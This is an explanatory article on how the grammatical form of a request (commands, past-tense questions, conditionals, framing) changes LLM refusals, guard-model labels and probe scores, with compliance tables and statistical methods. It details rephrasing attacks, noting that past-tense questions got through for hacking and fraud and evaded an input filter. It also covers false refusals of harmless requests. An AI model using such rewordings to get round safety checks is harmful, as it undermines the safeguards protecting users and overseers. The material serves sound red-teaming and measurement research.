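# How the grammatical form of a request affects refusal, safety classification and monitoring

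## Form, content and the systems that react to them

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for harmful help. Here, "form" means how a user phrases a request, and "content" means what the request asks for. A change in form can make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, or refuse one it would otherwise answer. It can also affect the filters that screen messages, the programs that grade replies in safety tests, and the detectors that read the model's internal activity.

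Suppose someone wants to open a locked suitcase without the key. Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, study refusal with eight grammatical forms of each request. For the suitcase, the eight look like this:

| Form | The suitcase request |
|---|---|
| Command | Explain how to open a locked suitcase without the key. |
| Present question | How do people open a locked suitcase without the key? |
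| Past question | How did people open a locked suitcase without the key? |
| Future question | How will people open a locked suitcase without the key? |
| Passive question | How is a locked suitcase opened without the key? |
| Statement | I would like to know how to open a locked suitcase without the key. |
| Conditional | If someone were to open a locked suitcase without the key, how would they do it? |
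| Noun phrase | Methods for the opening of a locked suitcase without the key. |

Grammatical mood is the sentence type that signals a speaker's purpose. The command is in the imperative mood, the questions are interrogative and the statement is declarative. The conditional ("if someone were to") is only loosely a mood, since English forms it with the helper verb "would" and not with a special verb ending, but research on refusal treats it as one. Tense places an event in time and is the only difference between "do people open" and "did people open". Voice is the relation between an action and its participants. In the active voice the subject performs the action ("people open the suitcase"). In the passive the subject undergoes it, and the sentence can omit whoever performs it. Nominalisation turns a verb into a noun, as when "open" becomes "the opening". The last row of the table has no main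 verb, so it has no tense and doesn't say who does the opening.

Some rows differ from the command in more than one respect. The past question, for example, changes both mood and tense, so comparing it with the command cannot show which change made the difference. Earlier work on the past tense had changed both at once, and Klerings and colleagues put all three tenses in question form to separate their effects. The past question differs from the present question only in tense, and the passive question differs from it only in voice.

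### What the eight forms share

Philosophers of language distinguish the content of an utterance from its force, which is the act a speaker performs with it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Speech Acts*). "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" all have the same content, that the door is shut, but a speaker uses the first to ask, the second to order and the third to assert.

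Mood helps signal force, as do intonation and context, but it does not determine force on its own. "Can you pass the salt?" has the grammar of a question about someone's abilities, but at a dinner table it is a request. The suitcase statement literally reports a wish, but it is also an indirect request, and a chatbot that replied "Noted" would have missed that request.

Šekrst and Karlić (2026) apply this distinction to chatbots in *How To Do Things With Prompts*. They class "Translate the song" as a direct request, and "Can you translate this song?", "I need this song translated" and the fragment "translate song" as indirect ones. A question that seeks information, such as "Who wrote this song?", is also direct, because its grammar matches its purpose. All these forms are in everyday use. Among the requests in a sample of 1,000 English prompts that people sent to ChatGPT in 2025 and later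 shared publicly, 28% were commands, 31% were information-seeking questions and 42% were indirect forms, with a few prompts counted twice. Someone who phrases a harmful request as a question may therefore be writing as they usually do, without trying to get round a safeguard.

A user who wants information can ask how to do something or tell the model to explain it, and both requests call for much the same reply. Some philosophers go further and treat every question as a kind of command, so that "Who is at the door?" amounts to "Tell me who is at the door!" The harm a reply can do depends on what it contains, whatever the grammatical mood of the request. This is the main reason to expect safety decisions to depend on content.

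Changing the form of a request can also change some of its content, though. "How did people open a locked suitcase without the key?" can be a question about the history of luggage, and a paragraph on the locks of the 1950s would answer it in full. A response to the command has to describe something that works today, while the future question can be answered with guesses about locks that do not exist yet. When the content differs in this way, there may be a good reason for a system to treat the two versions differently.

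### Grammar and framing

Form also covers framing, the setting a user puts around a request. The setting may be a story: "Write a scene in which a traveller loses her key and opens her suitcase in a hotel room." It may be a hypothetical: "Imagine an airport where every luggage key has vanished. How would the staff open the suitcases?" Or the user may assign a role: "You are a locksmith who teaches beginners. Explain how to open a locked suitcase without the key."

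The role example puts a sentence in front of the original command without changing the command itself, so framing and grammar can vary independently. A frame adds people, places or a purpose, which a change of grammatical mood need not do. This difference matters when interpreting a change in a model's behaviour, because a frame can alter what counts as a good reply. A scene can satisfy its reader even if the heroine's trick with the zip would never work, but instructions that don't work are useless. A frame also makes the prompt longer and changes its vocabulary, and either could affect a model by itself.

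The conditional is a borderline case. Klerings and colleagues label it "hypothetical" in the instructions they used to generate their rewordings, and "if someone were to" does set up an imagined case, though it contains almost no detail. Kim (2026), in *Same Intent, Different Actions*, uses "framing" more broadly, for social cues such as a claim of authority, a note of urgency or an offer to take responsibility for the outcome. Kim puts these cues before Korean requests and keeps the task and the available tools fixed. The cues supply no fictional setting, but a claim that a manager has approved the task adds new information, whether true or false. None of the eight suitcase sentences adds anything comparable.

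### How a model learns to refuse

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across a large body of writing. Most of its habits as an assistant, including refusal, come from a later stage called post-training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on the open model of the same name, describes post-training as supervised fine-tuning, then preference tuning, then reinforcement learning.

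In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate sample replies, which are refusals when the request is harmful. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) requires such replies in its training data to begin with a short refusal statement, followed by at least two sentences of explanation. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares plain imitation with a variant in which written reasoning precedes the decision. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI produces such reasoning. Developers attach the relevant safety policy to a request and have a model reason about the policy before it answers. A second model discards the unsafe answers. Each training example then pairs the original request, without the policy text, with the remaining reasoning and answer, so the trained model has to recall the policy on its own.

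Preference tuning trains a model on pairs of replies to the same request, making the better reply more probable relative to the worse one. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) takes its pairs from the model's own output. The model answers each harmful request three times. If it refuses at least once and gives an unsafe answer at least once, the refusal becomes the preferred reply and the unsafe answer becomes the rejected one.

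In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies instead of learning from samples, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. In traditional refusal training, the score depends on whether the model chose correctly between complying and refusing. Yuan and colleagues criticise this approach for teaching a model when to refuse but little about what makes an output unsafe. They propose safe-completion training, which scores the reply itself for safety and usefulness. This allows the model to give general guidance while withholding the dangerous detail.

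Olmo 3's safety data is mixed with many other kinds of training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the totals, which are about 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs. The rest includes ordinary chat, mathematics and exercises in following precise instructions.

Trained refusal is a disposition that post-training leaves in the model's weights. The model has no separate component that checks for harm and returns a yes or no. It responds to the conversation with text, and a refusal is one kind of text it can produce. Someone still has to judge whether a given reply is a refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies replies as full compliance, partial compliance or non-compliance based on what they deliver, since a model may say it cannot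 help and then help.

### Guard models, judges and probes

A guard model is a separate model in a deployed system that labels the user's message, the chat model's reply, or both as safe or unsafe, often with a category of harm. Llama Guard 3, from Meta, has 14 such categories. The guard model does not talk to the user, and the operator decides what happens after an "unsafe" label and may block the exchange. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes layers of this sort around GPT-5, with checks on the input and output as well as training of the model itself. A block by the filter and a refusal by the model can be hard to tell apart from the outside, but Li and colleagues could separate them in their data because blocks came back as error messages and refusals as sentences. The difference is important for anyone studying form, because a request stopped by the filter provides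 no evidence of how the chat model would have handled that wording.

In an evaluation, a safety judge reads a model's reply, usually together with the request, and decides whether the reply was harmful. Researchers need judges because a test can produce thousands of replies, too many for people to read. The same software can serve as guard and judge. Klerings and colleagues score their experiments with WildGuard, a guard model, and count a request as answered only if WildGuard labels the reply both compliant and harmful. A guard model's mistake lets a dangerous message through or blocks a harmless one, whereas a judge's mistake makes the published figure for another model wrong.

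A probe does not take in text at all. It is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers that the model computes at each of its layers as it processes a prompt. Its output is a score or a label, for example "harmful". The probe that Klerings and colleagues use is about as simple as a probe can be. At each layer they average the activations over all the tokens (word pieces) of a prompt and subtract the average for the training prompts, which gives a vector h. They do this for a set of prompts already known to be harmful or harmless, and take the mean of each group, μ_harmful and μ_benign. A new prompt then gets the score

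s = cos(h, μ_harmful) − cos(h, μ_benign),

where cos, the cosine similarity, measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. They average s over the layers, and a result of zero or more counts as harmful. A probe like this can flag a prompt that the model goes on to answer, since it measures what the model represents and not what the model does. Developers can run probes as monitors alongside a deployed model, and researchers use them to find out whether a model that failed to refuse had registered the harm.

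### Two errors and the main question

Form can lead a system to answer a harmful request, or let one through, because the wording doesn't resemble what the system learned to stop. It can also lead a system to refuse a harmless request because the wording does resemble it. This second error is a false refusal, as when a traveller who has lost her key gets a lecture on theft. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A model that refused everything would never give a harmful answer, as OpenAI observes, but it would be useless. A low rate of harmful answers across all eight forms is therefore a good result only if the model still helps the traveller in all eight, so a test of form needs harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

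Both errors stem from what the system has learned. Developers want a model to follow the rule "refuse if the request is harmful", but training on examples may instead produce the rule "refuse if the request is harmful and phrased like the training examples". If every harmful request in the training data were a command, both rules would give the same result on all of those requests, so nothing in them would favor the intended rule. The rules would give different results only later, when a user phrased a harmful request as a question.

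A model need not follow either rule strictly. Harmfulness and familiar phrasing might each make it more likely to refuse. Form would then make no difference to flagrant requests but would decide borderline ones, and the model could refuse a harmless request because its form looks suspicious. Other accidental cues can have the same effect. *How I Aligned Your Model* mixes ordinary instructions into its safety data because the data would otherwise pair short requests for a task almost exclusively with refusals, and a model could learn to refuse short requests.

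Guard models, judges and probes also learn from labelled examples, so any of them could have learned the narrower rule. This would be especially troublesome in a judge, because researchers rely on judges to find out whether the other systems have the same problem.

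## How to test whether form alone changes the outcome

A model that refuses harmful commands may be reacting to the harm, the command form or both. To tell these apart, a tester changes the form of a request, keeps its content the same and checks whether the outcome changes. The test uses a matched set, such as the eight suitcase sentences, in which several versions of one request differ in form but should ask for the same thing.

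If one collection of harmful commands is compared with another of harmful questions, the two will probably differ in topic as well as form. A difference in the model's compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that it answers with harmful content, may then be due to topic. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) found a compliance rate of 46% for requests involving copyrighted text, the highest of any category. Suppose a model answers 46% of copyright requests and 2% of all others, whatever their form. If one in ten of the commands and four in ten of the questions involve copyright, the compliance rate will be about 6% for commands and 20% for questions. Questions will look three times as dangerous even though form has no effect.

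Existing collections of harmful requests differ in form. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) point out in *SORRY-Bench* that AdvBench, a popular collection, consists entirely of commands. They assembled 440 commands, ten for each of 44 topics, some new and some from earlier collections. They then reworded each command in 20 ways, including as questions, in slang and in other languages. Each topic therefore has the same weight in every version.

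### Building the set and collecting verdicts

Safety-trained models sometimes refuse to reword a harmful request. Klerings and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B five attempts per request and wrote the missing test versions by hand. Dropping those requests would have skewed the test towards milder ones. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, produced most of their rewordings with machine translation, which does not refuse. They also fixed the text in advance so that every model received identical wording. Some earlier studies had the tested model reword the requests itself, which mixes up its skill at rephrasing with its safety.

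The tester next checks that each version still asks for the same thing, then sends them all to the model with the same system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), randomness setting and limit on reply length. Zhou, Yao and colleagues cut replies off after 256 tokens and note that a long answer might stop before its harmful part. If questions draw longer introductions than commands, even a shared limit could make questions look safer than they are.

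A safety judge then labels each reply. Its mistakes can create a difference between forms where none exists, as a formula from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, makes clear:

expected measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Here α is the true compliance rate, TPR (true positive rate) is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of other replies that it wrongly calls harmful. Suppose that for both commands and questions, the true rate is 5% and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies. If it wrongly flags 2% of the other replies to commands but 8% of those to questions, the measured rates will be 6.4% for commands and 12.1% for questions. The judge's overall accuracy would not show this difference in false positive rates, so a tester needs to check accuracy separately for each form.

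Klerings and colleagues hand-labelled 120 replies from different models and request forms, and their labels matched their judge's on 91.7% of them. In nine of the ten disagreements, the judge labelled the reply a refusal and the human labelled it compliance, which suggests that the published compliance rates are slightly too low.

### Comparing within pairs

Take an invented test with 100 harmful requests, each put once as a command and once as a question. The model answers 5 of the commands and 17 of the questions with harmful content. Because the requests are matched, the tester can also see what happened to each one:

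| | Question answered | Question not answered |
|---|---|---|
| **Command answered** | 3 | 2 |
| **Command not answered** | 14 | 81 |

The 84 requests with the same outcome in both forms don't help show which form is riskier. Of the other 16, 14 changed from unanswered to answered when the command became a question, and 2 changed the other way. The exact McNemar test calculates how likely a split at least this lopsided would be if form made no difference. Changes in the two directions would then be equally likely, like heads and tails in 16 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of two or fewer heads is (1 + 16 + 120)/2¹⁶, or about 0.002. Doubling it to include equally lopsided splits in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.004, so chance is a poor explanation.

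The size of the effect is 12 percentage points, with a standard error of

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √(16 − 1.44) / 100 ≈ 3.8 points,

where b and c are the two counts of changes and N is the number of requests. Two unrelated collections with the same compliance rates would give a standard error of 4.3 points. The advantage grows when the same requests tend to succeed in both forms, because pairing removes the variation between easy and hard requests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting paired differences and their standard errors whenever two models answer the same questions, and the reasoning carries over to two forms of the same request.

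The flip rate is the share of items whose verdict changes when only the form changes:

flip rate = (b + c) / N = (14 + 2) / 100 = 16%.

The flip rate can be high even when the average effect is zero. If eight requests had changed in each direction, the compliance rates would have been equal, but the flip rate would still have been 16%. Zhou, Yao and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reworded requests as paraphrases, Chinese translations, mixtures of English and Chinese, and indirect questions. Average compliance changed little between versions. But 5% to 13% of the requests, depending on the model, got no harmful answer in the original wording and got one in at least one of the four rewordings.

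Only 6 of their 20 McNemar tests reached significance, but this is weak evidence that the other rewordings had no effect. The test uses only the requests whose outcome changes between wordings, and half of their comparisons had 26 or fewer of these. With 26, a study has a good chance of detecting an effect only if at least about 78% of the changes go in the same direction. With five, the result cannot reach the usual 0.05 threshold even if all of them go in the same direction (p = 0.0625).

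Testing many forms brings the opposite risk, since one may appear statistically significant by chance. Zhou, Yao and colleagues used the Holm correction, which lowers the threshold for the smallest p-value as the number of tests grows. With seven rewordings, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/7, or about 0.007. The invented result meets this threshold.

Rewordings of one request tend to succeed or fail together, so 100 requests in eight forms are not 800 independent observations. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, instead of individual paraphrases.

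### Several tries and the worst of several forms

A user who gets a refusal can simply ask again. Klerings and colleagues therefore sample ten replies to each version and count a request as answered if at least one reply is harmful. If the model gives a harmful answer with probability p on each independent try, the probability of at least one in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

With p = 0.05 and k = 10, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With p = 0.15 it is about 80%. A 10-point difference on a single try becomes a 40-point difference within ten, so the choice of measure greatly affects the headline figure. For the small model Gemma 2 2B, Klerings and colleagues report a gap of 60 points between the command and the weakest form within ten tries, but 24 points when the model gives one reply without random sampling. The larger figure describes the risk from a persistent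 user, and the smaller one is closer to what happens when someone asks once.

The formula applies to one request at a time. An average compliance rate of 5% could mean that the model answers every request 5% of the time, in which case the rate within ten tries is 40%. It could also mean that the model always answers the same five requests in a hundred and never answers the rest, in which case the rate stays at 5%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw this when they varied the randomness of Llama 2's replies. The average rate on a single try stayed near 20% across most settings, while the rate within 49 tries rose with randomness because more requests gained a small chance of success.

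Both forms also need the same number of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a published comparison in which one attack scored 89% and another 31%, because the first could succeed on any of 392 replies per request and the second had only one. A request that has a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. A tester who tried many rewordings but took only one reply to the plain command would make the same mistake.

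The worst-form gap is the compliance rate in the model's weakest form minus its rate for the plain command:

worst-form gap = max over f of C(f) − C(command),

where C(f) is the compliance rate for form f. Picking the highest of several measured rates pushes the result up. Suppose all eight forms have exactly the same p of 0.05, so that each has a true rate of 40% within ten tries. Measured on 100 requests, each rate will typically miss the true value by about 5 points in one direction or the other. The highest of the seven rewordings will then come out at about 47% on average, giving a worst-form gap of 7 points where no gap exists. Counting a request as answered if any of the seven rewordings works is a different measure, and raises the figure much further. The user now has 70 tries, and 1 − 0.95⁷⁰ is 97%.

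Klerings and colleagues use a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, to account for the choice of worst form. In each of 10,000 rounds, they draw 100 requests at random from their 100, allowing repeats and keeping all the forms of a request together. They then find the worst form in that sample and subtract the command's rate from that form's rate. The middle 95% of these gaps is the confidence interval. They reselect the worst form in each round because an interval based on a form fixed at the start, such as the conditional, would ignore the possibility that another form was really the worst.

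Reselecting the worst form in each draw does not remove the upward bias, however, because each draw again picks a maximum. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the worst form on half of the requests and measuring its gap on the other half. The problem is probably not serious in the study by Klerings and colleagues, where the smallest gap among 16 models was 15 points, about twice what this kind of selection alone would produce.

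### The noise floor

A tester can measure the noise floor, the rate at which verdicts change on identical input, by sending the same text more than once. If a model answers a request with probability p on each try, two replies to identical text will get different verdicts with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 9.5% for p = 0.05. A flip rate of 16% between commands and questions could therefore be largely noise. The 14 to 2 split in the direction of those flips is harder to attribute to noise, since random changes would go both ways about equally often.

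Larsen measured this noise in four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters by sending each harmful request five times at each of several temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the likeliest next token, the five verdicts were mixed for 5% to 12% of requests, depending on the model. At temperature 1.0, the range was 13% to 24%. Some of the noise came from the judge. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical replies to 154 requests, and the judge still gave mixed verdicts on nine of them.

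Zhou, Yao and colleagues, by contrast, repeated 370 requests five times at temperature 0 on two other models and found no change in verdict, although the wording of the replies often changed. Their judge made a yes-or-no decision about harm and ran at temperature 0, whereas Larsen's chose among refusal, partial compliance and full compliance and ran with its default randomness. These differences may explain much of the contrast, and they mean that a noise floor measured in one study can't be assumed to apply to another.

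The baseline also has to cover the same number of runs as the comparison. A verdict has more chances to change across five repeats than between a single pair of runs, so Larsen's percentages would be too strict a standard for flips between one command and one question. Repeated runs can also provide a baseline for judges and guard models. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) had several judges each score the same replies three times. One judge gave inconsistent scores on 4.8% of replies, more than its flip rate under any change of style, so they drew no conclusion about its sensitivity to style.

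### Discrimination and threshold

If a model answers more harmful questions than harmful commands, it may be worse at recognising harm in questions. Or it may recognise harm equally well in both forms but be less inclined to refuse questions of any kind. Testing only harmful requests cannot separate these explanations, which is another reason to include harmless ones.

Signal detection theory provides a way to separate them. As *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) describes it, the theory models an observer who reports a signal whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. Applied to refusal, the signal is harm and the report is a refusal. Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Then

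d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The first measure, d′, is discrimination: how well the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The second, c, is the threshold, and a lower value means that the model refuses more readily. Since z is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers usually add half a refusal to each count and one to each total before dividing.

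To continue the invented example, count every harmful request that the model did not answer as a refusal, and suppose that it also refuses 20 of 100 harmless commands. The result for questions now depends on how many harmless questions it refuses. (The figures leave out the small correction.)

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 95% | 20% | 2.49 | −0.40 |
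| Questions, if harmless refusals fall | 83% | 6% | 2.51 | 0.30 |
| Questions, if harmless refusals stay the same | 83% | 20% | 1.80 | −0.06 |

If refusals of harmless questions fall to 6%, the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before and has only become more permissive. If they stay at 20%, it has become worse at distinguishing them. Making the model refuse questions more readily would restore safety in both cases, but in the second it would then refuse more harmless questions than harmless commands.

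The threshold often shifts when something other than the request changes. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, kept the requests fixed and varied the system prompt for 13 models. The prompts changed the threshold more, and more consistently, than they changed discrimination. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a blank white image to requests that didn't mention an image. This clearly changed refusal of both harmful and harmless requests in 14 of 22 model settings, and both moved in the same direction in each of the 14. Neither study tested grammar, but their results make it plausible that an effect of form could come from a shift in threshold.

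The formulas for the two measures assume that the evidence is equally spread out for harmful and harmless requests, which one pair of refusal rates cannot confirm. Zhang and colleagues therefore also counted the changes within each set of requests separately, without using these formulas. The choice of harmless requests matters too, since a language model can easily tell bomb-making from cake recipes. Klerings and colleagues used a more demanding benchmark, in which the harmless requests cover subjects close to those of the harmful ones.

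### Do the rewordings ask the same thing?

All these calculations assume that the versions in a matched set make the same request. Speech act theory helps show when they do.

The philosopher J. L. Austin introduced the term "illocutionary force" because words alone may not determine which act a speaker is performing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a bow, which could be a mark of respect or a reaction to indigestion. John Searle, who developed Austin's theory, explained how a speaker can perform one act by performing another. "Can you tell me how to open a locked suitcase?" is literally a question about ability. A request for help only makes sense if the listener is able to give it, so the listener can infer the request from the question. Some philosophers object that the sentence is only a question, though it serves the purpose of a request. A tester doesn't need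 to settle that dispute, because on either view the speaker wants instructions, which "Yes, I can" wouldn't provide.

A historical account fully answers the question about the past, so a listener doesn't need to infer a request behind it. Context might imply one, for instance if the speaker had just said she was locked out of her luggage. Without such context, the model has no clear evidence of whether a request is intended.

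A practical check is whether a full answer to the literal question would give the speaker what the command asked for. For plain requests for instructions, the command, "Can you tell me how to" and "I would like to know how to" can usually be treated as equivalent. The present-tense question and its passive version are also close to the command, since a full answer to "How do people open a locked suitcase?" describes a method that works. The conditional also asks for a method, but a general sketch may be enough to answer it, and a bare list of names could be enough for the noun phrase. The past and future questions need the most caution, because a change of tense is the most likely to alter what the user wants.

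Even the safer equivalences can fail when a command asks for a finished product. "Write a letter of complaint to an airline" asks for a letter, while "How do people write a letter of complaint to an airline?" asks for advice. The benchmark that Klerings and colleagues reworded includes requests for writing such as blog posts, so a tester needs to check that each reworded request still asks for the same thing, as well as whether the two forms are generally equivalent.

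Human readers can check whether a rewording keeps the intent of the original by judging whether the same reply would satisfy both. They should do this without seeing the model's replies, which could bias them. Zhou, Yao and colleagues used a language model for this check. It classified the intent as preserved in 92% to 94% of paraphrases, translations and mixed-language versions, but in only 82% of indirect questions, some of which had softened a request into an abstract question.

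They then excluded the rewordings that had failed the check. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one version fell only from 27.8% to 25.9%, and for two other models it did not change. Changes in meaning therefore explain little of their result. However, the same language model judged both intent and harm, so a mistake it made in both tasks could have gone unnoticed.

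Grading the content of the reply also helps. Xie and colleagues and Li and colleagues both do this, so a reply that sounds willing but gives no real help counts as a refusal. People can apply such a rule consistently. The two annotators in the study by Li and colleagues agreed on the level of compliance for all 100 replies they both labelled. For a test of form, the judge should compare every reply with the original command, as it did in the study by Zhou, Yao and colleagues. If that command asked for instructions that work today, a reply that gives them counts as compliance even if the reworded request asked for history, but an account of how travellers opened trunks in the 1950s does not.

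If compliance rates under this rule differ, one form elicits more harmful content than another, whether or not the two versions mean the same thing. A difference in refusal rates is harder to interpret. A model that refuses the command and answers the past-tense question with harmless history may have handled both correctly. Only checking whether the two versions mean the same thing can show whether the model should have treated them alike.

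## Commands, questions, conditionals and tenses: effects on refusal

### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, asked whether a model that refuses a harmful command will also refuse when the user asks how people did the same thing in the past. They used the 100 harmful requests in JBB-Behaviors, a dataset from the JailbreakBench benchmark. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request, originally a command, as a past-tense question. They made 20 attempts per request, each with a new rewording and a new reply, and counted the request as answered if at least one reply was harmful.

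With GPT-4 as the judge, the compliance rates were as follows. (R2D2 is a research model with extra training against automated attacks.)

| Model | Direct request | Past question | Future question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 42% |
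| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

The size of the effect depends heavily on the judge. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate of harmful replies to past-tense questions was 53% when judged by GPT-4, 25% when judged by Llama 3 70B and 61% when judged by a set of fixed rules. But under all three judges, the rate was higher for past-tense questions than for direct requests in all eight models.

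The number of attempts also affects the results. GPT-4o answered 57% of the past-tense questions on the first attempt. This is the fairer figure to compare with the 1% for direct requests, which do not appear to have had 20 attempts each.

Questions in the past tense worked almost every time for hacking, fraud and economic harm. They worked less well for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because such requests contain words that signal harm in any tense. They also tended to fail when the request was for something very specific, such as a poem glorifying a particular event, which is hard to request through a question about the past.

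Andriushchenko and Flammarion also tested o1-mini and o1-preview, early OpenAI models that reason at length before answering. The past-tense rates were 84% and 78%. The summaries of the model's reasoning often mentioned that a request might be harmful, but the model then answered anyway because the question was about history. Many answers were vaguer than other models' answers, for example general advice on writing an article instead of the article itself. OpenAI's input filter for these models blocked 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense questions, so it accounted for some of the difference between the two forms.

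Their main explanation is that the refusal examples in training data differ from past-tense questions, so the refusals models learn don't carry over to those questions. Refusal training in English does carry over to other languages, and they suggest this is because a model represents the same idea similarly in two languages but has to represent past and present differently. When they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense questions, it learned to refuse them, but it also refused more harmless requests. They had two hypotheses for why past-tense requests were refused less often than future-tense ones. Training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, or models may treat historical questions as more innocent.

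The experiment can't show how much of the increase is due to tense, because the rewording also turned every command into a question. One of the three examples in GPT-3.5 Turbo's instructions also switched to the passive voice. Another changed a request to write a social media post into a question about how people had encouraged the behaviour in the post, so it no longer asked for a post.

### Eight forms in 16 models

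Klerings and colleagues put the same 100 harmful requests and the benchmark's 100 harmless ones into the eight forms shown earlier in the suitcase example. They tested 16 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), a smaller and a larger one from each of eight families. WildGuard classified the responses, and the compliance rates are for ten tries.

All 16 models had a substantial worst-form gap, ranging from 15 percentage points for Tulu 3 70B to 71 points for Apertus 8B. The conditional was the weakest form for every model. Such agreement across seven rewordings would almost never happen by chance, although the models were given the same requests and may share some training data.

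Larger models did not reliably have smaller gaps. In the Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek families, the larger model had a wider gap than the smaller one. Gemma 2 2B, which is not one of the 16 models, had the 60-point gap mentioned earlier. The gap fell to 25 points in the 9-billion-parameter version, then grew in the 27-billion-parameter version.

Klerings and colleagues take the wider gaps as a sign that larger models in these families memorise surface patterns more readily. A simpler explanation could be that the larger models are better at refusing commands but no better at refusing conditionals, since the gap is the compliance rate for conditionals minus the rate for commands. If compliance fell from 10% to 2% on commands and stayed at 60% on conditionals, the gap would grow from 50 to 58 points, yet the model would be safer overall. Developers may also train the two sizes differently.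 The two Llama models, for instance, come from different releases, 3.1 and 3.3.

### Separating mood from tense

Because all three tenses appear as questions, Klerings and colleagues could measure the effect of asking separately from that of tense. Both raised compliance.

The full counts for Gemma 2 2B apparently come from single replies without random sampling. The model gave a harmful answer to none of the 100 commands, 11 of the present-tense questions, 17 of the past-tense questions and 12 of the future-tense questions. Turning a command into a question therefore accounts for 11 points of the 17-point difference between commands and past-tense questions, and changing the tense from present to past accounts for the other 6.

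The effect of mood is clear even in this small sample. Since the model answered no commands, all 11 changes went in the same direction, and the exact McNemar test gives p ≈ 0.001. The effect of tense is less certain because the published counts don't show how many requests the model answered in both the present and past tense. Depending on that overlap, p could be from 0.03 to 0.34.

A conditional such as "If someone were to open a locked suitcase without the key, how would they do it?" is itself a question, so it is better compared with the present-tense question than with the command. Gemma 2 2B answered 24 conditionals and 11 present-tense questions. This difference is significant however much the two groups overlap (p between 0.0002 and 0.04), so the hypothetical wording had an effect beyond that of asking a question.

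In the 2024 study, future questions raised GPT-4o's compliance rate from 1% to 61%. Much of that rise may have come from turning commands into questions and from trying 20 times, rather than from the future tense itself. For Gemma 2 2B, the future question was hardly riskier than the present one. The conditional drew more harmful answers than the past question did, even though it doesn't mention the past, so the results can't be explained only by models treating questions about history as innocent.

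Klerings and colleagues describe the weakness as a failure to refuse requests in forms other than the command, but statements don't fit this description, since Gemma 2 2B answered only 2 of the 100 harmful ones. "I would like to know how to open a locked suitcase" has no imperative verb, but like the command, it makes clear that the speaker wants instructions. "How do people open a locked suitcase?" could come from someone who is merely curious, and the noun phrase, which drew 21 harmful answers, doesn't mention a speaker. The model may therefore respond partly to how openly the user asks for help, and grammatical mood is one sign of that. The eight forms can't separate this effect from an effect of mood itself, because none of the questions is in the first person ("How do I open it?").

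### A shift in threshold

Klerings and colleagues also counted how often Gemma 2 2B refused the harmless requests, so its discrimination (d′) and threshold (c) can be calculated for each form. The last two columns below give these values, which are calculated from the counts in their table and do not appear in their paper. The calculation uses the formulas given earlier, with the small correction for rates of 0% and 100%.

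| Form | Harmful refused (of 100) | Harmless refused (of 100) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 100 | 25 | 3.25 | −0.96 |
| Statement | 98 | 30 | 2.48 | −0.72 |
| Passive question | 90 | 8 | 2.64 | 0.06 |
| Present question | 89 | 16 | 2.19 | −0.11 |
| Future question | 88 | 16 | 2.14 | −0.09 |
| Past question | 83 | 17 | 1.88 | 0.00 |
| Noun phrase | 79 | 13 | 1.91 | 0.16 |
| Conditional | 76 | 8 | 2.08 | 0.34 |

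For the command, the corrected refusal rates are 100.5/101 for harmful requests and 25.5/101 for harmless ones, which correspond to z-scores of 2.58 and −0.67. The difference between the z-scores is d′ = 3.25, and half their sum with the sign reversed is c = −0.96.

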